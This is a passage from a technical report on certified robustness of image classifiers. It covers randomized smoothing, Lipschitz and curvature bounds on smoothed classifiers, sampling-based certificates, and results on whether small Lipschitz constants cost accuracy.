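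In control, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train networks to prove that a controlled system stays stable. They use networks with a preset Lipschitz constant because it lets them write explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives, which speed up verification. They acknowledge that such networks are less expressive.

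### Averaging over noise makes any classifier smooth

Randomized smoothing needs no special layers. Let f(x) be 1 if a base classifier assigns x to a given class and 0 otherwise. The smoothed probability of that class is

p(x) = E[ f(x + δ) ]

where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The function f jumps at the decision boundary, but p has derivatives everywhere. Its gradient is

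∇p(x) = E[ δ f(x + δ) ] / σ²

To bound the slope, pick a unit vector u. The slope in that direction is the average of (u · δ) f(x + δ), divided by σ². Since f lies between 0 and 1, the average is largest if f is 1 wherever u · δ is positive and 0 elsewhere. It then equals σ/√(2π), which gives the Lipschitz constant

L = 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ

Differentiating again gives the curvature in direction u as the average of ((u · δ)²/σ² − 1) f(x + δ), divided by σ². This is largest if f is 1 exactly where u · δ exceeds σ in size, and most negative if f is 1 exactly where it doesn't. Both extremes have the same size, so

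β = √(2/(πe))/σ² ≈ 0.48/σ²

The smoothed classifier has L = 1.6 and β = 7.7 when σ = 0.25, and L = 0.40 and β = 0.48 when σ = 1. These constants hold for every base classifier, including ReLU networks, transformers and Goodfellow's staircase, but they give no guarantee for the base network itself.

Dividing p − ½ by L would give a valid radius, but a better one exists because p can't be steep when it is close to 1. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, give a short proof that Φ⁻¹(p) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. A class keeps its majority as long as p stays above ½, where Φ⁻¹ is zero, so

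radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter derived this radius in 2019 and showed that no larger radius can be certified from p alone. If the base classifier's boundary is flat, the smoothed prediction changes at exactly this distance.

### A guarantee with high probability

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the method classifies many noisy copies of the image and derives a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence. A typical setting is 10,000 copies and an error probability of 0.001 per image. With that error probability, up to about ten certificates in a test set of 10,000 images could be invalid on average.

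Sampling also caps the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit on p is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With σ = 0.25, no image can have a certified radius above 0.80.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report figures for a strong version of the method, in which a diffusion model removes most of the noise before a vision transformer classifies the image. The column for radius 0 gives ordinary accuracy:

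| Data set | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% |

At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best figure is 57.0%, compared with 31.6% for the small 1-Lipschitz network at radius 0.42. But the smoothed classifier has about 137 million parameters, and certifying one image took 14 seconds on a single graphics card, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass. The ImageNet figures are higher partly because a perturbation of Euclidean size 0.5 changes each value less when spread over the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image than over the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image.

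More noise lowers both constants but makes the images harder to recognize, so Sun and colleagues use a second smoothed network to set σ for each image. The certificate remains valid within the region where that σ provably stays the same. On CIFAR-10, this method with retrained classifiers reached a certified accuracy of 45.3% at radius 0.5 and 8.8% at radius 1.75. The off-the-shelf classifier with σ fixed at 0.5 reached 49.5% at radius 0.5 and 0% at radius 1.75.

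An upper bound on the runner-up class's probability allows a somewhat larger certified radius, but the data determine which class is the runner-up, so the bounds must hold for all classes at once. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample showing that it is not valid to divide the error probability by two, as if only two classes mattered. Dividing it by 1,000 for ImageNet is valid but more conservative than necessary. The paper's method uses a first batch of samples to merge unlikely classes into groups, which usually leaves three to five groups to test.

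### Why the gradient adds little to smoothing

A smoothed classifier is β-smooth, so its gradient should allow a larger certificate. Levine and colleagues derived the largest radius that p and its gradient norm can guarantee together. Gradient information helps most if the gradient is zero. For that best case, these are the radii in multiples of σ:

| p | p − ½ divided by L | Standard radius, Φ⁻¹(p) | Smoothness formula with β, zero gradient | Best possible, zero gradient |
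|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 1.27 |
| 0.99 | 1.23 | 2.33 | 1.42 | 2.58 |

The smoothness formula from earlier in this report gives nearly the best possible radius when p is small. At high confidence, its radius falls further below the best possible one because β must bound the largest curvature that any base classifier could produce.

The last column shows why Levine and colleagues call their result negative. In the table, the gain over the standard radius is at most about 0.43σ. It shrinks as the gradient grows and disappears if the base classifier's boundary is flat. The gain is small because a boundary can be nearby even when the gradient is zero. The other classes can lie in two slabs on opposite sides of the image instead of surrounding it evenly. Each slab needs only half of the remaining probability, so moving towards one of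 them still changes the prediction fairly soon.

Estimating the gradient takes so many samples that much of that gain is lost. The certificate needs an upper bound on the gradient norm, which Levine and colleagues get by multiplying pairs of noise vectors for which the base classifier gives the right class. (Their text has "lower bound", but their theorem gives an upper one.) They prove that the number of pairs has to grow in proportion to the number of input values. By their formula, limiting the error in the squared norm to a tenth of its largest possible value takes about 21 million pairs for a 7-by-7 image and 1.3 billion for a CIFAR-10 image. In their experiments on MNIST digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, clear improvements appeared only with 10 million samples. Mohapatra and colleagues found the same certificate independently, and the number of samples their estimator requires grows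 only with the square root of the number of input values.

Levine and colleagues also developed dipole smoothing, a variant that needs less computation and classifies x + δ and x − δ together. If both noisy copies are misclassified, no single direction leads towards both, so they are less of a threat than two errors on the same side. The number of samples doesn't depend on the image size. With a million samples, dipole smoothing modestly enlarged many certificates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mainly the small ones, while large certificates typically shrank by less than 1%.

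The curvature limit applies to every smoothed classifier, so it also means that smoothing can't approximate every Lipschitz function, whereas some 1-Lipschitz architectures can, at least for a single output.

### Smoothing a classifier that is already Lipschitz

The standard radius allows for the worst-case base classifier, whose output jumps from 0 to 1. If the base classifier outputs a probability with Lipschitz constant L, rising from 0 to 1 takes a distance of at least 1/L. Delattre and colleagues prove the resulting bound on the slope of the smoothed probability.

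With L = 4 and σ = 0.12, as in their example, a jump would give the smoothed probability a slope of up to 3.3 at p = ½, while a ramp of width ¼ gives at most 2.8. The certified radius near the decision boundary could therefore be about 18% larger. The advantage disappears when p is close to 1, or when σ is large compared with 1/L and the noise blurs the ramp as if it were a jump.

Delattre and colleagues describe the radii in their experiments as approximations, because they estimate L by searching for steep points within 0.15 of each image. This search gives only a lower bound on L, and it covers too small a region. The theorem needs a constant that holds wherever the noise may land, and noise with σ = 0.12 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 6.7 on average.

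A sound Lipschitz bound would be useful for a network built to have a small one. For LiResNet, which was designed for Lipschitz certificates and trained on noisy images, the local estimate was 4.8 and the product of layer constants was 6. Using 6 would lower the largest slope at p = ½ from 3.3 to 3.1, a gain of about 8%. For an ordinary ResNet-110, training with noise of σ = 1 reduced the local estimate from 235 to 3.8, but the product was about 10¹¹, so the theorem would add almost nothing.

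### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that networks with few parameters have to be steep if they fit noisy data. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of input dimensions and p the number of parameters. Up to constants and logarithms, any network that fits the labels more closely than their noise level satisfies

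L ≥ √(nd/p)

The theorem makes three assumptions. The labels contain some randomness that the inputs don't explain. The network's output depends on its parameters in a controlled way, which holds for ordinary networks with weights of bounded size. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a moderate Lipschitz constant is close to its average on almost all inputs. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of several such distributions.

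The main idea of the proof is to compare the number of functions in a family with the probability that any one of them fits random labels. On inputs of length about 1, a fixed L-Lipschitz function differs noticeably from its average with probability roughly e^(−d/L²). To match random labels at n independent inputs, it has to do so repeatedly, which has probability roughly e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains about eᵖ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

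CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 150 million. A network with 50,000 parameters would need a Lipschitz constant of around 55 to fit noise in the labels, while one with 150 million could have a constant of around 1. These are rough estimates, because real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. The trend matches Khromov and Singh's measurements, in which the largest networks fitted random labels with gentler slopes than smaller ones.

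Under the law, a network must be large to have a small Lipschitz constant, but a large network can still have a very large constant. The law applies only to networks that fit the noise in the labels, and it does not show that a small constant prevents correct classification.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that a small Lipschitz constant doesn't have to reduce accuracy if the classes are separated. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, each class's score can be defined as minus the distance to the nearest input of that class. Each score is 1-Lipschitz, so the margin between two scores has a constant of at most 2. The correct class leads by at least 2r at every input, which certifies a radius of r with perfect accuracy. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels are about 0.21 apart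 in ℓ∞, almost seven times the usual attack radius of 8/255. This shows that accuracy and robustness are compatible on such data, but it doesn't provide a way to learn a function that also works on new images.

*Pay Attention to Your Loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) shows that a 1-Lipschitz function can reproduce the decisions of essentially any classifier. The signed distance to the decision boundary is such a function, however complicated the boundary is. This is consistent with the law of robustness. That law fixes the scale of the outputs by requiring them to fit the labels, but a 1-Lipschitz function can make the same decisions with smaller margins.

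Béthune and colleagues conclude that the loss, particularly its temperature, controls the balance between accuracy and robustness. Entesari and colleagues report results for two versions of an SLL network that share a Lipschitz bound of 1. The version trained for lower curvature classifies 4 percentage points fewer images correctly but certifies 5 percentage points more at the largest radius.
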